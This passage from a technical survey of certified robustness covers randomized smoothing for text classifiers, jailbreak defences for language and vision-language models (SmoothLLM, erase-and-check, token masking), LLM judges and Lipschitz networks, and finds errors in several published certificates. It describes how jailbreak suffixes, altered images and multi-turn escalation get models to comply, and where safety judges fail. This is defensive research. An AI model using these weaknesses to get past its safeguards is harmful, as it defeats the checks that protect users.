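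On some tasks, a classifier can still be accurate when most of the words are hidden. Using RanMASK, Zeng and colleagues certified more than half of the texts in AG News, a set of short news items on four topics, against any change of five words. On SST-2, which contains single sentences from film reviews, the corresponding number was two words. *MaskPure* (2024) lists RanMASK's accuracy on AG News as 96.2% when it hides 40% of the words and 91.1% when it hides 90%, the setting used for the five-word result.

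However, some of these radii rely on an approximation. Class A can lose only the votes it had on copies that show a changed word, so RanMASK multiplies Δ by β, A's share of the vote on those copies. This is correct if β is known, but β depends on which words the attacker changes. The method replaces β with p_A, A's share of the vote on all copies, which assumes that A's share doesn't depend on which words are visible.

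That assumption fails for the words an attacker would choose. Suppose each copy of a 50-word review keeps ten words, and 65% of the copies are classified as "negative". Under the shortcut, the "negative" share after one word changes is at least 0.65 × 0.8, or 52%, so the review is certified. But if the review contains "dreadful" and every copy that shows it is classified as "negative", replacing that word can change the result for all of those copies. They make up 20% of the total, so the "negative" share can fall to 45%. The exact rule requires a share of 70%, so it correctly leaves the review uncertified.

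### Letting a language model fill in the blanks

A model trained on complete sentences may do badly on text that is mostly blanks. The text counterpart of a denoiser is a language model that restores the sentence before the classifier reads it. In 2024, Jiabao Ji and colleagues proposed self-denoising, in which the same large language model fills in the blanks in a masked copy and then classifies the completed text.

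The proof still holds if the model fills in the blanks without access to the hidden words. Two identical masked copies then produce the same distribution of answers, and the filling-in counts as part of the base classifier, as a diffusion model does for images.

In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared masking with and without self-denoising. With the open model Vicuna on SST-2, self-denoising raised ordinary accuracy from 84.2% to 90.4%. On AG News, it reduced the success rate of TextBugger, an attack that alters words and characters, from 47.1% to 34.4%. These tests support self-denoising independently of any certificate. However, self-denoising is slow because the language model has to rewrite every noisy copy before classifying it.

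CluCERT is about 6.8 times faster because it replaces the rewriting with a synonym lookup. It first asks a language model to shorten the text to its most important words, then masks random words and fills the gaps with synonyms. Next it groups the completed copies by meaning and discards all but the largest group. The rest vote. With ChatGPT-3.5 as the classifier, Wang and colleagues report these average certified radii, in words:

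| Method | SST-2 | AG News | GSM8K (maths problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| Self-denoising | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

The proof does not support CluCERT's radii. It assumes that the original and changed texts give the same masked copy whenever the changed word is hidden, but the method fills each gap with a synonym of the hidden word, so the copies differ. The method also discards copies, which causes the same error that Khilji and colleagues found in filtered image smoothing. Finally, the bound contains a factor for the worst-case chance that a visible change alters the prediction, but the method again uses p_A instead.

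Wang and colleagues applied the shortening step to all three methods, so it affects every row of the table. A radius of three therefore means three words of the shortened text. One change to the original might alter which words the language model selects, and so produce several changes in the shortened text.

*MaskPure*, which also masks and refills text, reports a median radius of one word on AG News when it hides only 10% of the words. A quick calculation shows that this radius is impossible. A changed word would remain visible in about 90% of the copies, so no valid certificate from the vote could cover it.

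### Deleting words instead of masking them

Masking preserves the number of words, so its certificate does not cover insertions, but a certificate based on random deletion does. RS-Del, which Zhuoqun Huang and colleagues introduced in 2023 to certify malware detectors, deletes each element of the input independently with probability p_del and closes the gaps. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) extended RS-Del from two classes to many and applied it to text.

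Deletion noise can cover insertions because it can turn texts of different lengths into the same shorter text. If the attacker replaces r words, the noise deletes all r of them with probability p_del^r. What remains then has the same distribution whichever text it came from, so Δ is 1 − p_del^r. Replacements turn out to be the worst case, which gives a radius for edits of any kind:

r = log((2 + p_B − p_A)/2) / log(p_del), rounded down to a whole number

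With p_del = 0.8, p_A must exceed 0.70 to certify against one edit, 0.86 for two and 0.988 for three. These thresholds are almost the same as those for masking that keeps ten words of 50.

Attackers who can make only one kind of edit are easier to resist. If p_del is 0.9 and A leads by 90% to 10%, the formula certifies four edits of any kind. The same reasoning certifies five edits if the attacker can only insert words, and fifteen if the attacker can only delete them. Deletions do little damage because the smoothed classifier already discards nine words in ten.

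Huang and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on texts with deleted words and tested it on five datasets. Three of them concern tasks that people have a reason to attack: spam detection (SpamAssassin) and the detection of unreliable news (LUN and SatNews). The table shows the median certified radius in edits, with the highest value that the formula allows:

| Deletion rate | Highest possible | AG News (38 words) | IMDB (231) | SpamAssassin (228) | LUN (270) | SatNews (385) |
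|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 90% | 6 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| 95% | 13 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| 99% | 68 | 0 | 6 | 25 | 19 | 16 |

IMDB reviews have much smaller radii than SpamAssassin emails of about the same length, so length alone does not explain the differences in radius. A review's sentiment may depend on one adjective, while evidence of spam appears throughout an email. At a deletion rate of 95%, the spam classifier receives about eleven words and is right 97.8% of the time, compared with 98.0% without smoothing. At 99%, an AG News item usually loses every word, and accuracy falls to 25%, the same as guessing among four topics.

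CERT-ED was more accurate than RanMASK on the four datasets with longer texts and had equal or slightly larger median radii. It also ran about three times as fast, because the classifier processes only the words that remain. On AG News the results were mixed, probably because masking preserves the positions of the few visible words. Both methods used 4,000 noisy copies and a failure probability of 5%, fifty times the usual 0.1% for images.

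### A deletion rate that depends on length

Deleting 90% of a 40-word text leaves four words, but deleting 90% of a 1,000-word text leaves 100, far more than most classifications need. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, therefore raise the deletion rate with length, so that about the same number of words, k, remains in every long text. For a text of N words, the rate is

1 − k/N, or a fixed minimum if that is higher

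If the minimum deletion rate is 90% and the average text has 230 words, k is 23, and a 1,000-word text gets a deletion rate of 97.7%. Replacing words doesn't change the text's length, so its deletion rate stays the same. The highest possible radius against replacements therefore rises from 6 words at the 90% rate to 29 at 97.7%.

Insertions and deletions complicate the proof because they change the text's length and therefore the amount of noise, so the original and edited texts produce the same shorter copies with different probabilities. For each combination of insertions, deletions and replacements, the program finds the base classifier that matches the measured vote but would lose the most votes for A after the edits. It raises the number of edits until one combination could change the winner. The program doesn't need to try individual texts, because the bound depends only on the two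 lengths and on how many words the texts share in the same order.

Compared with CERT-ED and RanMASK, the adaptive rate increased the average certified radius by more than 50% and reduced ordinary accuracy by at most two points. A second version, AdaptDel+, uses the training data to search for the best number of words to keep in each length group. It did best at large radii. The gains came mostly from long texts. For the shorter half of Yelp reviews, the advantage was moderate and inconsistent.

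Huang and colleagues also report that the median certified region contains up to 30 orders of magnitude more texts, which corresponds to only four or five more edits. A 230-word text has 230 positions and about 50,000 possible words for each, so each additional edit multiplies the number of texts by roughly ten million.

### One framework for four operations

Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, give each operation its own noise and its own unit of distance.

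For synonyms, the noise picks close ones more often than distant ones. The certificate limits the sum of the ranks, where a word's closest synonym has rank 1. The radius is the larger of

log(p_A/p_B) / 2ε and −log(1 − p_A + p_B) / ε

where ε is 5 divided by the number of synonyms in use. With 250 synonyms and a vote of 99% to 1%, the radius is about 195. That would allow the attacker to replace every word in a 50-word text with any of its three closest synonyms, or one word with a very distant one.

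For reordering, the noise shuffles words within groups. The radius limits the total number of places by which words move, and equals λ(p_A − p_B), where λ sets the extent of the shuffling. This formula is too cautious if the noise shuffles the whole text, because no reordering can then affect the smoothed classifier.

To certify against insertions, the method shuffles the whole text and adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings. Because of the shuffling, an inserted word no longer counts as moving all the others, so only the distance between its embedding and the embedding it displaces matters. The certified radius is the usual Gaussian one, measured in embedding space.

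For deletion, the noise blanks out each word's embedding with a fixed probability and shuffles the text. Let z be the largest k for which the noise blanks out exactly k words with probability at most p_B. The radius is the largest number of deleted words, d, for which C(z, d) is at most p_A/p_B. It shrinks as the text gets longer.

The results for BERT, at the best of three noise levels, are:

| | AG News | Amazon | IMDB |
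|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without smoothing | 93.7% | 94.4% | 91.5% |
| Synonyms, SAFER | 92.0% | 90.2% | 86.4% |
| Synonyms, Text-CRS | 92.8% | 93.6% | 89.6% |
| Reordering, Text-CRS | 95.6% | 94.8% | 92.4% |
| Insertion, Text-CRS | 93.6% | 94.4% | 90.8% |
| Deletion, Text-CRS | 94.6% | 93.8% | 91.4% |

The figures for Text-CRS look better than any others for text, but its certified accuracy appears to count every correct prediction with a certificate, however small the radius, which makes it close to ordinary accuracy. Some of the certified figures exceed the accuracy without smoothing, which is possible because they come from only 500 texts per dataset. Zhang and colleagues show that certified accuracy falls at larger radii, as it does for images.

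The different units make the radii hard to use. Huang and colleagues left Text-CRS out of their CERT-ED comparison because it covers only some of the texts within a given edit distance. They argue that, by their definition, it certifies no edits for texts longer than two words. Text-CRS may still guarantee robustness to specific insertions whose embeddings are close enough, but a user cannot convert its radius into a guarantee that covers, for example, any two added words.

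### Whether a few words cover a real attack

Some published attacks do fit within these radii. In one example from CERT-ED, an attack called Clare got a spam email past an undefended classifier by inserting two words. The smoothed classifier had a certified radius of three edits, so the same attack could not have worked against it.

Other attacks have no fixed limit on the number of changes. TextFooler, for example, replaces important words with synonyms until the prediction changes. On IMDB it reduced an undefended classifier's accuracy from 94.8% to 8.0%, and CERT-ED's from 87.9% to 54.0%. Smoothing therefore helps well beyond its certified radius, but only as an empirical defence. Attacks that took longer than ten minutes also counted as failures, so an attacker with more time might do better.

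The certified radii are too small to cover paraphrase. Changing "The plot drags and the acting is poor" to "It moves slowly and the cast performs badly" takes six edits in an eight-word sentence. At a deletion rate of 90%, CERT-ED can certify at most six edits, whatever the text's length, and its median certified radius for short news items is three. SAFER allows every word to change, but only through one-for-one swaps from its table, so it does not cover this rewrite.

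Text-CRS excludes attacks on whole sentences, partly because Zhang and colleagues think it is hard to rephrase a sentence without changing its meaning. That is a weak reason now that language models paraphrase fluently. Word-level attacks do not reliably preserve meaning either. When Zhang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to compare successful adversarial texts with the originals, it rated only 73% as similar in meaning.

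Edit distance measures changes in the form of a text and is only a proxy for similarity in meaning, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge in *AdaptDel*. It can count a harmless rewrite as a large change and the insertion of "not" as a small one. Certificates that cover changes to only a few words are therefore most useful for long texts in which the evidence is spread out and the attacker has limited control, such as a news article with a few altered words. They offer much less protection against a spammer, who writes the whole message and can add a paragraph as easily as a word.

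## Certifying language and vision-language models

Smoothing counts votes for classes, but a language model returns text. The model will rarely give the same answer word for word to two noisy copies of a question, so if each distinct answer counted as a class, hardly any class would win a majority.

The usual solution is a judge, a second model that sorts each answer into one of a few classes. Seferis and colleagues describe three versions. For content moderation, the judge labels each answer harmful or harmless. For a robot, the classes are the commands it can carry out, such as moving forward or opening its gripper, and the judge only has to correct typos. For open questions, the judge compares each new answer with earlier ones and groups those that mean the same thing into a class.

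In the first two versions, the model and the judge together are the base classifier, and the smoothing theorem applies unchanged. The certificate covers the judge's majority verdict, but not individual answers, and it is valid even if the judge is bad. Near the edge of the radius, almost half of the answers may be harmful, so a service should return one of those judged harmless.

In the third version, the published procedure creates classes as the answers arrive and then counts votes from the same answers, so the classes depend on the sample. They can also depend on the order of the answers, because a judge may match answer 1 with answer 2 and answer 2 with answer 3, but not answer 1 with answer 3. A safer procedure takes one reference answer from a first sample, then draws new answers and asks the judge only whether each one matches the reference.

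### Noise on the image

Seferis and colleagues tested the content-moderation version on LLaVA 1.6, an open model that takes an image and a text prompt. Other researchers had shown that an attacker can make such models comply with a harmful request by altering the image, even one unrelated to the request. Seferis and colleagues kept the request fixed, added noise with σ = 0.5 to the image, used the language model Gemma 2 as the judge, and set the failure probability to 0.001.

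The average certified radius with 100 noisy copies was about 60% of that with 1,000 copies and about half of that with 10,000. For at least one request, the model mostly gave harmful answers under noise, so no number of copies could have certified a refusal. A few copies are enough to spot such cases before a full run.

On four A100 GPUs, ordinary inference took about 1.6 seconds. Processing up to about 50 noisy copies took hardly any longer, because the GPUs ran them in parallel. Certification took 2.8 seconds with 100 copies and 38 seconds with 1,000. The parallel copies add little overhead only if the GPUs would otherwise be idle. In a busy service, they take GPU capacity from other users' requests, as Seferis and colleagues acknowledge.

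The certified radii were similar to those of image classifiers, and 100 copies cannot certify a radius above 0.75 at this noise level. A change of that size, spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, shifts each colour value by half a brightness step. The certificate therefore covers faint alterations to a given image, but not changes to the wording of the request. It also doesn't restrict an attacker who can upload any image.

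### When the judge is wrong

Seferis and colleagues also argue that an imperfect judge does no harm. Let p be the true share of harmless answers, q the share that the judge labels harmless, and e the judge's error rate. Then

q = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e, so p = (q − e)/(1 − 2e)

If q is above one half and e is below one half, p is at least q. They conclude that the radius calculated from q is safe with any judge that is wrong less than half the time.

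The algebra is correct, but it assumes that the judge mislabels harmful and harmless answers equally often. Such errors pull the vote towards 50%, so the judged majority understates the true one. If the judge instead misses 10% of harmful answers and never flags a harmless one, then q = p + 0.1(1 − p). When only 45% of the answers are harmless, this judge labels 50.5% harmless, and with enough copies the procedure certifies a harmless majority that doesn't exist. When 90% are harmless, it labels 91% harmless, and the radius at σ = 0.5 rises from 0.64 to 0.67. This judge is wrong on less than 10% of all answers, so the general claim is false.

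If the judge misses at most a fraction m of the harmful answers, a different correction gives a lower bound of (q − m)/(1 − m) on p, regardless of how many false alarms the judge raises. For q = 0.9 and m = 0.1, this lowers the radius from 0.64 to 0.61.

Justifying a value for m is harder, because it must hold for answers to the specific request. Harmful answers to the same request tend to resemble each other, so a judge that catches 95% of harmful answers on a benchmark might miss nearly all the persuasive posts about one false claim. If m is an average miss rate, the guarantee holds at best on average across requests.

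Even average results from LLM judges are unstable. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on attacks, models and topics that differed from those used to validate them. Many performed close to random guessing, and averaging several judges did not solve the problem. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that statistical corrections for judge errors can fail when the calibration data differ from the test data.

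For an important certificate, people can check the judge's labels on the actual answers. If they read 1,000 randomly chosen answers that the judge labelled harmless and find no mistakes, they can be 99.9% confident that fewer than 0.7% of such labels are wrong for that request. Reducing q by that proportion gives a lower bound on p without any assumption about the judge.

### Noise on the prompt

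*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) introduced a defence against attacks that use automated search to find a string of characters to append to a harmful request. These strings are fragile enough that randomly changing 10% of their characters could cut the attack's success rate to below 1%. SmoothLLM makes several copies of the whole prompt, changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each, and collects the model's answers. A judge decides whether each answer complies with a harmful request, and the system returns an answer that matches the majority verdict.

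Its certificate assumes that an attack string is "k-unstable", meaning the attack fails exactly when at least k of the string's characters change. Under that assumption, the probability that the defence works can be found by counting. Suppose that a prompt has 240 characters, the last 100 are the attack string, and the defence changes 24 characters at random in each copy of the prompt. At least six of the changes fall within the attack string in 97.8% of copies. If k is 6, each copy defeats the attack with that probability, and a vote among ten copies almost never fails.

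Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna, two models with seven billion parameters. The attacks' success rate fell gradually as more characters changed and did not reach zero. For one attack on Llama 2, they fitted the success rate after k random replacements as

0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

which is 4.4% at k = 6 and never falls below 1.3%. Their revised certificate therefore lets an altered attack succeed with a probability of up to ε. With ε = 0.05, the chance that one copy defeats the attack in the example is at least 92.9% instead of 97.8%. The formula then gives the defence a 98.6% chance of success with three copies and more than 99.99% with ten.

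Those last figures are too optimistic if ε is an average over many attack strings. Suppose one string in 20 survives almost any alteration and the other 19 always fail. The average success rate is still 5%, but adding copies will not stop the robust string, and an attacker can use only that one. The analysis also excludes attackers who adapt to the defence.

An ordinary smoothing certificate uses votes measured on the input and covers every change of a given size. SmoothLLM's certificate depends on an assumption about how attacks behave, so a new kind of attack can make it false. It predicts how well voting will work against attacks like those already tested. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) derives an ordinary certificate for smoothed language-model defences by solving a knapsack problem over the possible noisy texts to find the worst-case base classifier.

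*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduces erase-and-check, which gives a guarantee over all added text up to a set length without using random noise. The method erases up to d tokens (words or pieces of words) from the end of a prompt, one at a time, and runs a safety filter on each shortened version. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If an attacker appended at most d tokens to a harmful request, one of the versions is the original request, so the method rejects the prompt if the filter recognises that request as harmful.

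With Llama 2 as the filter, the method certifies detection of 92% of harmful prompts. With d = 20, it labelled 97% of safe prompts correctly. Protecting against appended text takes only 21 checks per prompt, but the number grows quickly for other attacks. If the attacker may scatter 20 tokens throughout a 120-token prompt, there are about 3 × 10²² ways to choose which 20 to erase. The method also doesn't cover attacks that reword the prompt.

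### Hiding words from Llama-3

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies the masking certificate for text classifiers to Llama-3 8B. The method keeps the system prompt and chat template intact and hides a random subset of the user's tokens by blocking the model's attention to them, so the remaining tokens keep their positions. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned the model on masked prompts, and the smoothed classifier takes a vote between refusing and complying.

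Keeping 70% of the tokens reduced the success rate of a gradient-based attack from 84.2% to 1.2%. The success rates of two other automated attacks fell from 68.9% to 0.8% and from 72.1% to 1.5%. Accuracy on harmless tasks was 94.1%, compared with 96.5% without a defence and 74.3% with SmoothLLM. It is unclear what these accuracy figures measure, because the paper defines them as scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, but elsewhere gives an MMLU score of 67.9% for the same setting.

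The certified results depend on a theorem that is wrong as printed. It declares a prediction safe against r changed tokens if

p_A − p_B > 1 − 2P(Z = 0)

where P(Z = 0) is the probability that a masked copy hides all the changed tokens. The correct condition is the stricter one that applies to masked text classifiers. In this notation, it is

p_A − p_B > 2 − 2P(Z = 0)

Cheng and colleagues derive this inequality and then present it as the one in the theorem. They use the correct form in a later proposition but the wrong one in their certification algorithm.

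A four-word prompt shows that the difference matters. If each copy keeps two words, there are six possible copies, and changing one word affects three of them. P(Z = 0) is therefore one half, and the printed condition requires only that A is ahead. Suppose A wins by 4 votes to 2, and three of its votes come from the copies that contain one particular word. The printed condition certifies the prediction, but if an attacker replaces that word and all three copies switch to B, B wins by 5 to 1. The correct condition certifies nothing in this setting, because it requires a lead of more than 1 in vote share, which is impossible.

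The same problem invalidates the certificates at the recommended setting. With 70% of the tokens visible, A would need a lead of more than 1.4 to be safe against a single change, but no lead can exceed 1.

The table compares the reported radii, in tokens, with the largest radius each condition could certify for a very long prompt. These limits assume a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies and a failure probability of 0.001, the paper's settings.

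| Tokens kept | Reported median radius | Limit, printed condition | Limit, correct condition | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 90 | 6 | 34.2% |
| 30% | 21 | 26 | 1 | 56.1% |
| 50% | 15 | 13 | 0 | 65.8% |
| 70% | 8 | 7 | 0 | 67.9% |

At 50% and 70%, the reported radii are larger than even the faulty condition allows, so the algorithm and settings described cannot have produced them. None of the radii in the table is valid. A correct certificate for six tokens might be possible if the model saw only a tenth of the prompt, but the model's exam score at that setting is not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

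The low attack success rates don't depend on the theorem, so they are still evidence that the defense works against the three attacks tested. Even a corrected certificate would cover only replaced tokens, not added ones, and the gradient-based attack works by appending text.

### Changing the image and the text together

An attacker can change both the image and the text given to a vision-language model, and separate certificates for each do not guarantee robustness to both changes together. Suppose the correct class has 90% of the vote under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 on the image and masking that shows any given word in 30% of copies. An image change of size 0.5 leaves the class with at least 61%, and changing one word leaves it with at least 60%. The class keeps its majority under either change alone, but the two together could reduce its share to 37%.

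Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, calculate this joint worst case exactly. As in the Gaussian proof, they look for the worst-case base classifier, which returns A for every pair of noisy text and noisy image where the product of the two density ratios is below a cut-off. With text alone, many noisy copies share the same ratio, so an exact cut-off may not exist. The Gaussian noise on the image breaks these ties, and a simple numerical search finds the cut-off. If the text doesn't change, the result is the usual Gaussian radius.

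They tested the method on LLaVA-Guard, a model that classifies combinations of text and image as safe or unsafe, with a denoiser cleaning the noisy images first. The test set consisted of 400 memes in which the image and the caption each seemed safe alone but were unsafe together. The attacker could alter the image and append tokens to the caption. On the 100 memes for which at least one of the methods certified something, the results were:

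| Method | Average image radius | Average number of added tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Image noise only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text noise only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Both | 3.76 | 3.07 |

The image radius in the last row allows for one added token. With five or more added tokens, the method certified almost nothing. Replacing tokens anywhere in the caption was also much harder to certify (0.33 tokens on average), because changing one or two words often changes whether a meme is unsafe.

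The image radii are so large mainly because the system flags an input as unsafe if more than 0.0046% of its noisy copies (about one in 22,000) are judged unsafe, rather than requiring a majority. At σ = 1, an input with an evenly split vote has a radius of 3.91 under this rule and zero under a majority rule. Delattre and colleagues call the threshold conservative, which is reasonable if missing an unsafe input is much worse than a false alarm.

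However, the rule needs an almost perfect judge. If the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of the noisy copies of a harmless input, the system will classify that input as unsafe. The rule also needs far more samples than the certificate does. If an attacker has pushed the unsafe share down to just above the threshold, 10,000 copies will yield no unsafe verdict 63% of the time. Finding at least one with 99% probability takes about 100,000 copies. At the reported speed of 156 seconds per 10,000 for image noise, this takes 26 minutes on an H100 GPU, and every harmless input would need the full run.

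The test against added tokens also applies noise only to the appended part of the caption, so the defender must know where the original text ends. This assumption is realistic if the application supplies a fixed opening and the user adds the rest, but not if the user writes the whole message.

### Conversations and tools

In a conversation, the attacker can choose each message after reading the last answer. If every turn is safe with a probability of at least 95%, the guarantee is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, for ten turns and 36% for 20. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, try to slow this decline by grouping similar states of a conversation and bounding the risk within and between groups. For GPT-4o, they report lower bounds of 55% for five turns and 32% for ten. Under an attack that escalates gradually,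 the model stayed safe in 78% of the trials over five turns and 62% over ten.

The formal guarantee covers only messages within five character edits of a reference message, so it excludes that attack. The method also estimates its worst-case probabilities from samples, and it bases its groups on safe conversations, which may not include the states an attacker would seek out. The combined bound is one of the simpler bounds multiplied by a factor of at most 1, so it can't be larger than that bound, but the reported values for LLaMA-2 over five turns are 0.36 for the combined bound and 0.34 for the simpler one.

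Other work instead uses "certify" to mean bounding how often a model fails on randomly sampled inputs. *Lumos* (2025) describes a test that samples 1,000 three-turn conversations from a network of related harmful questions and uses a judge to check the answers. The results give a Clopper-Pearson bound on the model's failure rate for conversations drawn in the same way. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) does the same for agents that choose among external tools. These bounds are useful for estimating risk in a specified setting, but they don't cover an attacker who picks the worst conversation or tool.

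In *CAGE*, a paper on agents, Delattre, Wang and Cao (2026) consider it infeasible to smooth a language model that classifies whole transcripts, because text has too many dimensions and small changes can alter its meaning. They instead certify a much smaller decision about whether an action is still permitted if a tool's structured reply contains a limited error. In their example, a credit check gives a payment a risk score of 0.46, and the policy allows scores up to 0.60. If the record really came from a sanctions check, the limit would be 0.52. The payment would still pass if only the source were wrong, or if only the score were too low, by up to 0.10. If both were wrong, the score could be 0.56 against a limit of 0.52, so the system sends the payment to a person for review.

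CAGE checks every possible source and then certifies the numbers for each one. It can check the policy exactly if it exists as code, and uses smoothing only as a fallback for a learned gate whose internals are inaccessible. The certificate doesn't cover compromised tools, invented records or the language model's own reasoning. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar limit for multimodal models. Certification suits individual components such as image encoders, but the way models combine inputs, generate text and follow instructions remains largely uncertified.

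Long tasks are also harder to certify in practice, because taking 100 votes on a one-hour task requires 100 hours of computation. An agent that sends emails or makes purchases can't repeat those actions for every noisy copy, so the developer would have to run the votes in a simulation. The certificate would then apply to the agent's behaviour in the simulation, and to the real task only as far as the simulated tools return the same results as the real ones.

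## Choosing between smoothing and a network built to be verified

Someone who needs a robustness guarantee can smooth an existing classifier or train a new one whose layers limit the effect of any change to the input. The constrained network produces a certificate in a single run, with no sampling and no failure probability, but it is much less accurate on ImageNet.

### How one run can certify a prediction

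The usual design makes every layer 1-Lipschitz, so the whole network cannot increase the distance between two inputs. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on these networks, explains how this property makes it possible to calculate a certified radius from the winning class's lead over the runner-up.

If the input moves by an ℓ₂ distance r, the list of class scores moves by at most the same distance. The top class's lead over the runner-up shrinks fastest when the top score falls by r/√2 and the runner-up's rises by the same amount, so the lead can shrink by at most √2 × r. This makes the certified radius the lead divided by √2, so a lead of 0.4 certifies a radius of 0.28.

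In an ordinary network, a large lead does not guarantee robustness. On one CIFAR-10 image tested by Brau and colleagues, an ordinary ResNet-56 had a lead of 10.2, but that lead disappeared within a distance of about 0.07. A constrained network had a certified radius of 0.24 on the same image.

Many constrained networks use orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without changing distances. Training must also produce large leads, so the objective penalises any image whose lead is below √2 times the target radius.

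Attention, the central operation in transformers, doesn't fit this design because it multiplies the input by itself, so there is no limit to how much a small change can affect the output. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of constrained convolutional networks. The owner of a pretrained transformer would therefore have to replace it with a different kind of network.

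### Whether the accuracy gap has closed

Zargarbashi and colleagues list results for both approaches on ImageNet at an ℓ₂ radius of 0.14. A smoothed ResNet-50 has 56.1% certified accuracy with 2,000 calls per image, while LiResNet, a constrained network from 2023, has 35.0% with one call. The architectures differ, and the smoothed network would probably score higher with less noise, because σ = 0.5 is a lot for such a small radius.

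*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) raised the constrained result to 41.2% with a network of two billion parameters, about 40 times as many as LiResNet. Earlier methods recomputed an orthogonal matrix from unconstrained weights at every training step, which was slow. LipNeXt instead uses updates that keep the matrices almost exactly orthogonal, and corrects the remaining error after each pass through the data. It also replaces convolutions with an operation that shifts some of the features by one position.

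The table compares LipNeXt with the diffusion pipeline of Carlini and colleagues. Each column combines two configurations, one for small radii and one for radius 1.0.

| | Smoothing an existing model | Training a constrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Queries only | Control of the architecture and weights |
| Training needed | None, if a suitable denoiser exists | Full training from scratch |
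| Calls per certificate | 10,000 | 1 |
| Guarantee | Correct with a chosen probability, such as 99.9% | Deterministic |
| Changes covered | ℓ₂ with Gaussian noise, others with other noise | The measure used in the design, here ℓ₂ |
| ImageNet accuracy without attack | 82.8% (77.1% for radius 1.0) | 57.0% (41.0% for radius 1.0) |
| Certified at 0.14 | At least 71.1% | 41.2% |
| Certified at 1.0 | 54.3% | 22.4% |

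The 71.1% was measured at radius 0.5, so it is a lower bound on certified accuracy at radius 0.14. BEiT-large's extra training data explains part of the lead, but a plain ResNet-50 trained on noisy images also beats LipNeXt at radius 1.0, with 37%. The gap on ImageNet has narrowed since 2023 but remains large.

On CIFAR-10, the gap has nearly closed at small radii. LipNeXt, trained with extra images from a diffusion model, certifies 81.7% at radius 0.14 and 68.6% at 0.28, so it probably certifies about 72% at 0.25. The smoothing methods covered earlier reached between 70% and 80% at that radius, and the 80% came from a large transformer pretrained on other data. Smoothing is still ahead at radius 0.5, where the untuned transformer of Carlini and colleagues certifies 63.0%. LipNeXt certifies only 55.8% even at the smaller radius of 0.42.

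### How firm the deterministic guarantee is

Hu and colleagues argue that even a 0.1% failure rate makes smoothing unsuitable where guarantees must be absolute. The failure rate, α, can be made much smaller with the same number of samples, and the certified radius shrinks only a little, so their claim that lowering the rate takes far more samples is mostly wrong.

Constrained networks can also issue false certificates if their code is wrong. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check that found exploitable flaws in the published code of GloRo, an earlier constrained network. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits at radius 1.58, although many had adversarial examples within that distance.

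The power method, which estimates how much a layer can stretch a distance, is a common source of error. Its estimate approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes the certified radius too large. Low-precision arithmetic is another risk. If rounding let each of 100 matrices stretch distances by 0.1%, the network could stretch them by about 10%. An auditor should therefore use the final weights and high-precision arithmetic to calculate an upper bound on the stretching.

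### Changes to every pixel

An ℓ₂ certificate of either kind is weak against an attacker who changes every pixel slightly. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that an attacker can choose a kind of change that the certificate covers badly. Changing every value in a 224 by 224 image by one brightness step takes an ℓ₂ radius of 1.52. At that radius, the diffusion pipeline certifies at most 38% of ImageNet images. LipNeXt certifies at most 22%, the share it certifies at the smaller radius of 1.0.

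A network can instead be 1-Lipschitz for ℓ∞ changes. By the general form of the theorem in *Lipschitz Thinking*, its certified ℓ∞ radius is half the lead, whatever the size of the image. A lead of 0.1 would certify a change of almost 13 brightness steps to every value, while Gaussian smoothing with σ = 0.5 and 99% of the vote certifies 0.76 steps on the same image. It is hard to train an accurate network with such leads, but a network designed for ℓ∞ changes is still the better starting point when those changes are the main concern.

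### Constraining some layers and smoothing the rest

*SPLITZ* (Zhong and Tandon, 2024) combines the two approaches. It constrains the first few layers of a network, adds Gaussian noise to their output, and takes a vote over the remaining layers' predictions. Suppose the vote certifies a radius of 0.4 at the point where the noise enters, and the first layers at least halve every distance near this input. An attacker then has to change the input by at least 0.8 to produce a change of 0.4 at that point. The certificate covers only the region around the input where the bound on the first layers holds.

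On CIFAR-10 at radius 1.0, SPLITZ reaches 43.2% certified accuracy, compared with 39.8% for the best earlier smoothing method it was tested against. On ImageNet, the two methods are within about one percentage point of each other at radii from 1.5 to 3.0. The hybrid needs retraining and still takes thousands of samples, so its users give up the main convenience of each approach for a modest gain.

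Another option is to smooth the input as usual and use the base classifier's own Lipschitz constant to prove a larger radius. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula for this, but it needs a reliable bound on that constant. For an ordinary ResNet-110, a search near the test images suggests a value of 235, while multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives a bound of 23 billion. The search might miss the steepest point, so the paper presents the larger radii as approximations.

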